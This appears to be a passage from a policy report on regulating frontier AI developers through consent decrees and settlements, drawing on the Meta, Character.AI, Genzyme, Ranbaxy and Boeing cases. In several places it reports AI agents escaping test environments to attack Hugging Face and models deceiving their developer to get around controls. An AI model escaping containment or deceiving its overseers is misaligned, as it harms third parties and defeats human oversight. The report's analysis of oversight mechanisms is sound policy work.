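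The appeals court did not decide whether the FTC may change the terms, and sent that question back to Kelly. In April 2026 the government argued that Meta had settled knowing that a statute lets the FTC modify its orders (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). At a hearing in November, Meta's lawyer replied that Kelly's court has exclusive jurisdiction (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The changes could stop Meta from using minors' data to train AI (Yuan and Swift, *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening*, 2026).

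Both sides have a reasonable point. Meta paid $5 billion partly for certainty, and companies will offer less in future settlements if an agency can add a ban on product launches three years later. But Meta's lawyers knew about the statute when they signed. Clearer drafting could have avoided much of the fight. In the 2012 settlement, Facebook expressly agreed that the FTC could modify the order. In a hearing transcript published by the FTC (2024), Meta's lawyer, James Rouhandeh, pointed out that the 2020 order had no such language and said one had to assume the omission was intentional.

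By early December 2026, 43 months after the FTC proposed its changes, none had taken effect. If the FTC had instead proposed rules for isolating AI test environments in May 2023 and met the same obstacles, the rules would still have been in dispute when agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's best model in May 2023 was GPT-4. By the FTC's decision in January 2025 it was o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, and by the appeals court's ruling that May it was o3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

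### What an election can undo

An agency can loosen an order much faster than it can tighten one. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a review of all the FTC's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and for the FTC to seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation."

Rytr was the first AI company to benefit. It sold a writing tool that could generate customer reviews. The FTC alleged in 2024 that this feature generated details its users never supplied, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr settled and agreed not to sell any service for writing reviews. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, about a year after making it final.

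The FTC reasoned that the complaint had shown only that people could misuse the tool, not that Rytr had broken the law. Banning a product for that reason, it said, would discourage useful AI. The commissioners who had approved the order thought the feature was good for little except deceiving shoppers, since an honest reviewer does not need a machine to make up the details. The FTC's legal objection is serious, and both Republican commissioners had raised it when they voted against the order in 2024. But the commission's membership had changed since then, while the statute and Rytr's past conduct had not.

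The FTC also reversed orders outside AI. In July 2025 it set aside two orders from oil mergers that had kept certain executives off company boards, about six months after finalizing them. Yet it has continued to pursue some technology companies. It has kept defending its power to tighten Meta's order, and by October 2026 it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither developers nor the public can safely predict what the FTC will want in three years.

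How quickly an order's terms can be revised depends largely on who objects. A company will fight stricter terms for years, but it has no reason to object when an agency offers to release it from the order. The people the order protects usually have no right to appeal.

The Supreme Court has since given presidents more control over these decisions. In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter. The termination letters called their continued service "inconsistent with my administration’s priorities," according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court voted six to three to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from being fired without cause. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme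 Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and that the president must therefore control it.

Supporters of the ruling think voters should be able to hold someone responsible for what the FTC does. Critics say it removes a check on presidents, and Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that people once saw these agencies as that kind of check. Under the ruling, a developer unhappy with its FTC settlement order can take its complaint to the White House, and a commissioner who refuses to go along can lose the job. A 20-year order has to withstand this pressure through five presidential elections.

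A decree that a court has entered is somewhat safer, because the government has to persuade a judge to end it. But no judge can make the government look for breaches. A second government with its own settlement can help. In January 2025 Minneapolis and the Justice Department signed a proposed decree on policing, but the new administration abandoned it in May, before a judge had approved it. The city's 2023 settlement with Minnesota's human rights department, which a state court had entered, stayed in force.

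### Can Washington override a state settlement?

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that have them. The order does not cancel state settlements. A president cannot repeal state law, and California's claims against OpenAI rest on general laws that long predate modern AI.

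Congress could still bar states from enforcing any requirement about how companies develop AI, although the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. If Congress passed such a statute, a developer could ask a court to end its duties under a consent decree, since a change in the law is one of the grounds for modification under *Rufo*.

The state's best answer might come from *American Airlines v. Wolens*, a 1995 case in which customers sued after the airline reduced the value of frequent flyer miles they had already earned. A federal law barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. The Supreme Court held that this law blocked the customers' claims under Illinois's consumer fraud statute but not their claims for breach of contract, because the airline had chosen its own promises. California could similarly argue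 that OpenAI chose the duties in its settlement. The comparison is imperfect, because a company that makes promises to a state under threat of a lawsuit looks more like a regulated company than an airline selling tickets does. The state could strengthen its position by having the developer agree to keep complying unless federal law makes compliance illegal.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company's new owner can remove safety measures without any change in the law. Character.AI runs a service on which people talk to AI characters, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. Several states began investigating it after a 2024 lawsuit blamed its chatbots for a child's suicide. The company later voluntarily restricted what minors could do on the service. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and proposed to sell or license nearly everything it owned.

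Two days later, 40 attorneys general from both parties warned the court that the restrictions were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). They listed nine conditions for any buyer of the service and its users' data. At the end of October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule their objections to the rules for the sale. The company then published a 48-page standard contract for bidders. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the contract included none of the nine conditions. Under the contract, investigations by attorneys general would also not count as a material problem with the business.

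The states did get an independent reviewer. Shannon's court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, and the federal official who oversees such cases chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert, according to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). Thompson can advise the judge about how a sale would affect users' privacy but cannot block the sale. By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed it. Character.AI had more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

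In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models, because the company might have used data it had no right to use. But a failing chatbot company loses users and staff every month the sale is delayed, and the families suing it may depend on the sale for any compensation they win.

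The auction ended in early December. A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid was cash. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Both deals still needed Shannon's approval, and he scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

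Leaving out the minors' accounts is a gain for the states, but it protects only existing chats. It does not stop the new owner from letting children back in or deal with anything the models may have learned from minors' conversations. The buyer says it is committed to high safety standards, which is the same kind of voluntary promise that worried the states in October. The buyer may also have little to lose. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a vehicle that a venture fund formed in November.

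With a consent decree, the states could have come to court with duties that already had legal force, instead of asking the judge to create them in a few weeks. But the decree might not have bound the buyer. Twitter's FTC order survived Elon Musk's purchase because he bought the company itself, which stayed bound. Smirks and Pangs is buying assets, so it would not take on the old company's duties unless the order or the sale terms required it to. Bankruptcy courts can also sell assets "free and clear" of many claims against the seller, and lawyers disagree about how far that power extends.

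### Clauses that help

The parties can make revision faster by separating the duties from the technical details. The order itself would require the developer to isolate dangerous tests, log them and report escapes. An appendix would list the connections to check and the kinds of test that the duties cover. The order could then set a timetable for updating the appendix:

> The parties shall review Appendix A every six months and before the Company first tests a more capable model. If they do not agree on a proposed change within 30 days, the Technical Expert shall decide whether the change is needed to maintain the existing level of protection. The decision takes effect after 14 days unless the Court orders otherwise.

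An update would take at most 44 days unless the judge stepped in, whereas Meta's case has lasted 43 months so far. The expert could close a gap that a new model had opened, but adding a new category of duty would still require consent or a judge's decision. That limit should make the clause easier for a developer to accept. It also answers Bedoya's concern, because each update has to serve a duty the company already has. Weakening the order should require the agreement of every government that signed it, a public comment period and the judge's approval.

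The order also needs an extension clause, so that the parties do not have to argue over extra time as they did in the Microsoft case. The clause could add a day to the order's term for every day the developer is in breach.

A clause about successors should follow the models as well as the company. In 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders without buying the company, so a clause that covered only a sale of the business would have missed the deal. A better one would cover anyone who gets the model's weights:

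> The Company shall not sell, license or otherwise transfer the weights of a Covered Model unless the recipient has agreed in writing to obey this order and to submit to the Court's jurisdiction.

This would also prevent the developer from publishing the weights for anyone to download, so a company that releases open models would need a separate rule. Applying the order to companies the developer buys, as the FTC has proposed for Meta, would also be useful, because otherwise the developer could move its riskiest tests to a new subsidiary. The state should also require at least 60 days' notice before any transfer. A bankruptcy may come with less warning, but a bank guarantee would help because the state can usually collect from the bank even while the developer's assets are tied up.

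Finally, several governments should sign the order, and each should have the right to enforce it alone. If one attorney general left office, the others could still hold the developer to it. California and some of the 15 Republican-led states that wrote to OpenAI in August would make a particularly durable group, since no single election is likely to replace all their attorneys general with officials who want to drop the case. But more parties also mean more disagreement about revisions, and a developer could reasonably refuse to answer the same question separately for each state. The states could choose one state to handle routine reports and appendix updates, while each kept the right to go to court over a breach.

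## Binding one company while its rivals stay free

A consent order binds only the developer that signed it, even if a dozen states can enforce it. Suppose OpenAI agrees to hold back each new model until outsiders have tested it. Anthropic and Google would not have to wait, and OpenAI could lose customers to them during the weeks of testing. If those customers moved to a developer that tests less, the settlement might leave the public worse off.

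Some rivals are also very hard to reach. California can sue a Chinese developer that sells to Californians, but it would need help from the Chinese government to inspect a test environment in Hangzhou. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately, and no court order can recall the copies.

Some duties hurt a careful developer's competitive position more than others. Isolating a hacking test takes engineering time and computing power, but few customers will leave because of it, since they never see the test environment. They do notice a late release or a model that refuses more requests. A developer's lawyers will probably argue that every duty helps its rivals, but that argument is strong only for duties whose effects customers notice.

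A state can lower the cost of such duties by making them depend on what rivals do. The developer in the earlier example would accept terms costing up to $130 million. Suppose a testing delay would cost it $200 million if its rivals faced no delay, but only $80 million if they had to wait too, because customers couldn't switch to a faster rival. The developer would refuse an immediate delay but could accept one that starts when its rivals accept the same terms. This report calls such a term a *parity clause*, and the states included a very large one in their settlement with Meta.

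### Meta's deal with the states

The states accused Meta of building features into Instagram and Facebook that drive compulsive use, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). A trial of claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began in Oakland in August 2026 and was due to run through October. Meta settled during the trial's second week with 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and admitted no wrongdoing.

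*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed payments at $12 billion and the maximum at $17.1 billion. Fortune (2026) found that even the governments that signed announced different guaranteed amounts, between $12.1 billion and $12.7 billion.

Meta has six months to make most of the product changes. It must cut teenagers off after two hours a day, lock them out overnight and hide like counts by default. It must also let them switch to a non-personalized feed, interrupt long sessions with prompts to take a break, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Within a year, it must distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified accuracy. Outsiders can check many of these duties with a phone and a teenager's account, which makes them easier to enforce than a duty to protect children "reasonably."

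Meta will owe the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept "substantively equivalent obligations" and comparable payments. It would then also have to block teenagers for more of the night and tighten their daily limit. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, which is plausible but also convenient for the company. Swift and Dinzeo (2026) point out in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that the deal's structure could help Meta by bringing its rivals under the same rules. California Attorney General Rob Bonta had his own reason to want the clause: "This is an industry-wide problem," he said, as quoted in OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026).

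Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered Meta's consent judgment on the day the parties filed it (PPC Land, 2026), after a hearing at which she pressed the lawyers on the details (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The HPE settlement, which was subject to the Tunney Act, took more than thirteen months to get approval. Meta's was not an antitrust case, so the Act's 60-day public comment period did not apply.

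### Meta's auditor

Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on an independent auditor. The auditor can see Meta's systems, raw data and internal documents, talk to its staff, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

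This is better designed than the FTC's early assessments, because the auditor can gather its own evidence and Meta has to respond to a serious finding. But Meta can veto any auditor candidate, and the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit founded by former platform employees, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public will probably never see the data. So parents will have to take the states' word on whether the limits work.

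### Supporters and critics

James Steyer, who runs the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the settlement proved that the prospect of "paying real money works." His colleague Holly Grosshans called the deal "not perfect" in Jackson (2026), *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, but praised its time limits, age checks and default protections.

Critics object that the settlement leaves Meta's business model alone. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, noted that infinite scroll remains. Swift and Dinzeo judge that Meta's core recommendation business is largely intact. Florida refused to sign and accused the other states of settling for "peanuts." New Mexico also did not sign and has won several cases against Meta, including a $25 billion privacy judgment, which is more than the most all 51 signatories together can collect under the child-safety deal.

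Other critics think the states got too much. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, argues that private settlements let states obtain rules that the First Amendment would stop them from passing as laws, and that affected users, including children, have no real chance to challenge those rules. A critique in Lawfare notes that the Supreme Court has repeatedly questioned how voluntary such restrictions are, so a company's consent may not solve the problem.

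This argument is much weaker against an order about AI test environments, because a rule against connecting a hacking test to the internet doesn't restrict anyone's speech. Rules on what a chatbot may tell its users would be easier to challenge.

### When states profit from signing up rivals

Keller calls the $5 billion a "bounty" that a company pays officials for imposing rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. By her figures, the average signatory gets about $235 million now and could eventually get $333 million, almost $100 million more, if the rivals sign. This gives attorneys general a strong reason to pursue TikTok, YouTube and Snap, but also a reason to accept whatever terms will count as equivalent, even if the evidence against a rival would support better ones. The rivals know this and can use it in negotiations.

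MLex reported in late August that none of the three had said whether they would match Meta's changes. TikTok moved first, settling with Alabama in September just before a trial. The settlement includes a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and prompts to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*). Some of the wording is identical to Meta's. Keller nevertheless finds TikTok's product commitments weak by comparison, which shows how much could depend on the words "substantively equivalent." A settlement with one state is also far from an industry standard.

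TikTok's settlement with Alabama also includes a bounty. The company pays $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if 40 other attorneys general settle within a set time, according to Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*. About 61 percent of Alabama's possible payout therefore depends on other states, compared with 29 percent of Meta's total that depends on other companies. Alabama now has a financial interest in Ohio settling with TikTok, even if Ohio would have done better at trial.

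The closest older comparison is probably the 1998 settlement between 46 states and the largest cigarette makers. The companies feared that smaller firms outside the deal would undercut them, so the settlement let them pay the states less if they lost enough of the market to those firms. A state could protect its share of the payments by passing and diligently enforcing a law that made the outside firms put money in escrow for future claims. The states passed the laws, then argued with the companies for well over a decade about whether their enforcement was diligent. Negotiators who tie money to a third party's actions should expect similar disputes and name a neutral person to settle them quickly.

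### Could a parity clause work for AI?

A parity clause would be a mistake for duties that protect outsiders from a developer's experiments. OpenAI should keep its agents from breaking into other companies regardless of how carefully Google runs its tests. The state should require containment, logs and incident reports immediately, and consider parity only for duties that lose a developer customers, such as a minimum period of outside testing before release.

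The parties would next have to decide which rivals must join. Meta's settlement names three. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said all three were already facing state enforcement or investigation, and told them, "You're next." An AI clause that named every serious competitor would let the least cooperative one block the stricter duties, and that could be a company in China that no state can force to negotiate. A market threshold would work better. The stricter duties could start when developers with, say, 70 percent of American revenue from frontier models had accepted equivalent terms or become subject to them by law. The parties would need to agree on who calculates that share.

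But a state can't make a rival settle without a claim against it. California can base a claim against OpenAI on a documented attack. If another developer had a similar test environment but no known victims, California would have to base its claim on the developer's misleading statements or on the risk of a future incident. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic might produce claims against both. Still, settlements alone are unlikely to cover the whole industry, so the stricter duties might never take effect.

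Negotiators sometimes include a "most favored nation" clause, which gives a company that settles early the benefit of any softer terms the government later gives another company. This makes settling first safer, which helps when each developer would rather wait. But a weak settlement also weakens every earlier one that has the clause. A state could apply the clause to payments, where a refund does little damage, but not to safety duties.

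Antitrust law limits how developers can coordinate. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models, they could be sued for restricting competition, and a good motive might not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Under a parity clause, each developer makes its agreement with the state rather than with its rivals, which reduces the antitrust risk but doesn't eliminate it. In 2001 a federal appeals court found that challengers to the tobacco settlement had adequately alleged an antitrust violation. It dismissed their case because companies are generally immune from antitrust liability when they petition the government, and it treated settling with the states as a form of petitioning. Three years later another appeals court was less willing to grant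 immunity early in a similar case, although those challengers eventually lost too.

The state can reduce this risk by writing the duties itself, meeting each developer separately and keeping prices and launch dates out of the terms. It should also watch the effect on newcomers. A panelist in Tech Policy Press's discussion of the Meta deal feared that it was a "Trojan horse" meant to keep out platforms built on a different model. A team of 50 safety engineers is a small expense for OpenAI but could be half the staff of a startup. Equivalent duties should therefore apply only to developers whose models are comparably powerful, and any payment should be proportional to revenue.

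### How one settlement spreads

A settlement's terms can affect other companies even without a parity clause. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog traced how this happened in privacy in their 2014 article on the FTC's "common law." In early cases, the agency mostly held companies to their own promises. Later, it also faulted practices that companies had never promised to avoid, often judging them against what the industry already considered good practice. Other companies' lawyers read the orders and adjusted, as Twitter's may have done over phone numbers collected for security.

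Copying terms from one order to the next also spreads their weaknesses. The FTC gave Facebook nearly the same assessment clause in 2012 that it had given Google in 2011, before it knew whether Google's worked. If the first AI order has a confidential auditor whose recommendations the developer can ignore, the next few probably will too.

Other companies can copy the terms of an order only if they can read them. Alabama released its TikTok settlement late on a Friday as an unsearchable file, and Keller had to prepare a usable copy. An AI order should be public except for details that would help an attacker, such as the staged escape attempts that inspectors plan to use. The order's description of what went wrong may be more useful to other developers than the duties it imposes, because their engineers can check whether their own test environments have the same flaw.

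One successful lawsuit also encourages others. Before the Meta deal, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, New Mexico won a $375 million verdict, the first that a state had won against a major technology company over harm to children, and a $567 million abatement order. A Kentucky school district also obtained a $27 million settlement. Each success made the next suit easier to justify, and families and school districts kept their claims even after Meta settled with the states. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks Meta may succeed in moving its industry toward strict age checks but will fail to stop the lawsuits. A frontier developer that settles with California should likewise expect similar suits from others, which is one reason it will resist publishing much about its incidents.

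Legislatures sometimes extend a settlement's terms to a whole industry. The 1998 tobacco settlement banned cigarette-branded hats and T-shirts, but only for the companies that signed. A 2009 federal law led to a similar ban for all tobacco companies. Philip Morris, already bound by the settlement, supported that law, and competitors nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because they thought limits on advertising would lock in the market leader. An AI developer under a strict order could likewise become a useful ally for a safety bill, since the bill would restrict its rivals too. Legislators would then have to check that the bill makes AI safer and doesn't just hinder those rivals.

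### What the state AI safety laws already require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to many developers at once. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise serious safety concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

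New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year, which no other state had required.

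| | Settlement | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only the companies that sign | Every developer above the law's thresholds |
| Speed | Almost three years for Meta, from complaint to judgment | About a year for SB 53, from introduction to taking effect |
| Detail | Can fix a particular company's systems | Usually leaves each developer to write its own framework |
| Public input | Often none before a judge approves it | Hearings, amendments and votes |
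| Expertise | Internal documents and testimony from the case | Outside experts, with little access to company records |

Settlements can be slow, despite their reputation for speed. In the Meta case, the states sued in October 2023, and the company's product changes are not due until early 2027. SB 53 took far less time, but it followed a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. A company settles quickly when it badly wants to close a deal, as OpenAI did in 2025, or when a trial is going poorly. A statute can pass quickly when the industry accepts its text, but winning that acceptance tends to make the text milder.

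Public input has also improved the statutes in ways a private negotiation would not. Before SB 53 passed, a group of experts convened by the governor published a report on frontier AI after taking comments on a draft. Prosecutors, however, can compel a company to hand over information it would never give a legislature. EPIC notes that the case against Meta relied heavily on the company's own research. Bonta could similarly learn from OpenAI's records how its agents got out, and write duties that address that failure.

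The statutes' definitions leave a settlement room to add a good deal. Under SB 53, a model's loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, though it might fit a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Someone would then have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Most of the 80-odd other losses of control that OpenAI reported to California might not qualify either. A settlement could require OpenAI to report every such event, including the harmless ones that often give the earliest warning.

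A settlement could also specify how a developer isolates its tests, whereas the statutes mostly require it to describe its own approach. It could put inspectors inside the company in 2027 instead of waiting for the Illinois audits. It could also set penalties large enough to matter, since the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53 is less than OpenAI's average hourly revenue in 2025.

These extra duties would still fall on OpenAI alone, and its complaint that the state is singling it out would have some merit if they lasted ten years while its rivals did nothing. The order could let each duty lapse once the government agrees that a statute imposes an equivalent or stricter one on all large developers. OpenAI would then have a reason to support the statute, and the state would keep every protection while the legislature decided.

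## Stopping work until an outside expert certifies it: drug factories and Boeing

Contaminated medicine can reach patients when a drug factory breaks the rules, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often starts its consent decrees with drug makers by banning production at the troubled plant. An outside expert then inspects the plant and certifies the repairs, the agency's own inspectors check the result, and work resumes when the agency agrees in writing. The drug maker has to show that it is fit to operate, whereas Google and Facebook could keep operating under their FTC orders unless somebody proved a breach.

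### Genzyme and the drugs nobody else made

Genzyme, a biotechnology company, made treatments for rare inherited diseases at a plant in Boston's Allston neighborhood. The plant closed temporarily in June 2009 after viral contamination, and patients ran short of Cerezyme and Fabrazyme (CHEManager, *Genzyme Says Terms of Plant Decree Finalized*, 2010). Genzyme was the only supplier of several such drugs (Healio, *FDA, Genzyme legal settlement may limit availability of thyrotropin alfa*, 2010). When steel and rubber fragments later turned up in some batches, the FDA let production continue because it feared worse shortages (Outsourcing-Pharma, *$175m fine for Genzyme after Allston troubles*, 2010).

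The two sides settled in May 2010. The *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, bans all drug production at Allston until the expert and the FDA are satisfied, but exempts Cerezyme, Fabrazyme and two other drugs. The exemption for one of them, Thyrogen, was narrow, and American distributors had to pass on a letter to doctors identifying the thyroid cancer patients the FDA thought needed it. Most other patients could prepare for their tests by going without thyroid hormone for a while, which is unpleasant but usually safe.

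Because the drugs were too important to stop, the FDA controlled how Genzyme made them. Genzyme had 10 days to hire an expert, who had to finish inspecting the plant within 120 days of the decree and report within another 20. The company then had 45 days to propose numbered repairs with a date for each. The expert verified each repair and reviewed the production records for each batch before Genzyme shipped it. After the expert certified the whole plant, the FDA could inspect it without warning before deciding whether to accept the certificate.

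Genzyme chose and paid its expert, much as Google and Facebook chose their assessors, but the FDA did not have to accept the expert's conclusions. Genzyme also had to reimburse the agency for its inspectors' time, at $87.57 an hour.

The daily penalties were modest. Missing a repair deadline cost $15,000 per affected drug per business day, up to $15 million a year. Being late on all four drugs for a full year would have cost Genzyme about that much, which it took in every 29 hours in 2009. Other terms were more expensive. Genzyme paid $175 million in past profits at the start, and the FDA could take 18.5 percent of the revenue from certain drugs if the company missed its final repair deadline or was slow to move the filling of vials to another site. The yearly cap did not apply to that share of revenue.

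The FDA usually has to ask a judge to shut an American drug plant, but Genzyme also agreed that the agency could order a halt by letter. If the letter cited a significant public health concern, the company had to obey immediately and could argue in court only while complying. The judge would then decide from the agency's written record whether its decision was arbitrary. Neither Google's technical committee nor the governments behind it have a power that works this quickly.

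According to PharmTech, Genzyme expected the repairs to take two to three years, followed by five years of outside audits. It could ask the court to end the decree only after 60 months of continuous compliance, so by its own forecast it would remain under the decree until at least 2017.

### Ranbaxy's false data

Ranbaxy, one of India's largest makers of generic drugs, gave the FDA false data about its products. A former employee, Dinesh Thakur, sued on the government's behalf in April 2007 under a law that rewards people who expose fraud. In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from two of Ranbaxy's Indian plants, but the company did not accept a decree until January 2012. FDAnews' *Ranbaxy Forfeits Exclusivity for Three ANDAs Under Consent Decree* (2012) reports that the decree barred Ranbaxy from making drugs for the US market at three plants in India and one in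 New York State until those plants met US standards.

To make its data reliable, Ranbaxy also had to audit its drug applications, withdraw any that contained false data and set up a separate office of data reliability, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. By August the FDA had withdrawn 27 applications at the company's request (Gaffney (2012), *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations*). Ranbaxy could owe up to $3 million for each new untrue statement in an application, up to $30 million a year, according to Fierce Pharma's *Department of Justice files consent decree of permanent injunction against Ranbaxy*. In May 2013 Ranbaxy paid $500 million to settle criminal and civil claims. Thakur received about $48.6 million of it (Skadden (2013), *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*).

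The FDA could add plants to the decree without filing a new case. It added one at Mohali in September 2013 and another at Toansa four months later. At Toansa, inspectors found that staff had retested failing materials until they got acceptable results, just as an AI developer might rerun a safety test until its model passed. The FDA did not lift its import ban on Mohali until 2017. The decree had not changed habits throughout the company, but it kept the affected drugs away from American patients in the meantime.

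### Boeing's agreement without a monitor

Boeing's case began with flight-control software on its 737 Max airliner that could automatically push the plane's nose down. In November 2016 two of the company's technical pilots realized that the software worked at much lower speeds than Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who set pilot training, but they didn't tell those officials. If the FAA had required simulator sessions instead of a few hours on a tablet, the plane would have cost airlines more to adopt. One 737 Max crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, together killing 346 people.

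In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but signed a deferred prosecution agreement to drop the charge if Boeing kept its promises for three years. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty; $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, and $500 million went to the families of the dead (U.S. Department of Justice, *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy*, 2021). Boeing also promised a program to prevent and detect fraud, and reported on its own progress. The department decided against an independent monitor, partly because it thought the misconduct was not widespread and had not involved senior management.

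On January 5, 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 Max about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, according to CBS News. Four bolts were missing from the panel, which factory workers had removed for a repair without leaving a record of it. *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates air accidents, blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its workers. It also faulted the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with how the company removed parts.

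The Justice Department declared a breach that May. Its reasons, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), describe failures similar to those in the accident but don't mention the accident itself. Boeing's own reviews had warned that doing assembly steps out of order could produce unsafe planes, yet executives prioritized moving planes through the factory. Workers often removed parts without creating the required record. Boeing received hundreds of reports of problems with the stamps that certify finished work, and some employees at its South Carolina plant had stamped steps that nobody had completed.

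Boeing had promised to prevent fraud, so the department had to present all this as a failure to do so. Missing paperwork counted because Boeing relied on such records when certifying to the FAA that each plane was safe. An outside monitor might have noticed the pattern sooner, but one hired to review anti-fraud policies could easily have overlooked the four missing bolts. The agreement would have been more useful if Boeing had also promised to keep accurate factory records and let an engineer check them.

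Boeing and the department then tried two more deals, which differed mainly in who would check on the company and how much power a judge would have.

| | 2021 deferred prosecution | 2024 guilty plea (rejected) | 2025 non-prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three years | Three years of probation | Two years |
| Outside checker | None | Independent monitor | Compliance consultant |
| Who picks the checker | Nobody | The government, from six candidates; Boeing could strike one | Boeing, with the government's approval |
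| Must Boeing follow the advice? | Not applicable | Not as a condition of probation | No, but it must explain a refusal |
| Judge's power to refuse | Very limited | Broad | Very limited |

The consultant under the 2025 agreement may not review Boeing's design, engineering or manufacturing decisions, which the agreement leaves to the FAA. The consultant's reports are confidential. Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and to spend at least $455 million on its own compliance, quality and safety programs.

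### Why the judge could not refuse

Judge Reed O'Connor, in Texas, rejected Boeing's guilty plea in December 2024. A federal judge can reject a plea deal that fixes the sentence in advance if the deal is too lenient or against the public interest. O'Connor objected to a clause on diversity in choosing the monitor, and to the court's exclusion from the monitor's selection and work. He also wrote that, after three years of government supervision and a breach, the attempt to make Boeing comply "has failed."

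In the next deal, prosecutors asked to drop the charge. They needed a judge's permission, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, tells judges to presume that prosecutors acted in good faith. A judge may refuse if, say, a prosecutor took a bribe or dropped the case to attend a social event, but not because the deal is bad. O'Connor dismissed the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), even though he agreed with families who said the agreement did not secure enough accountability to keep passengers safe. He also called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious," since Boeing had signed a confession.

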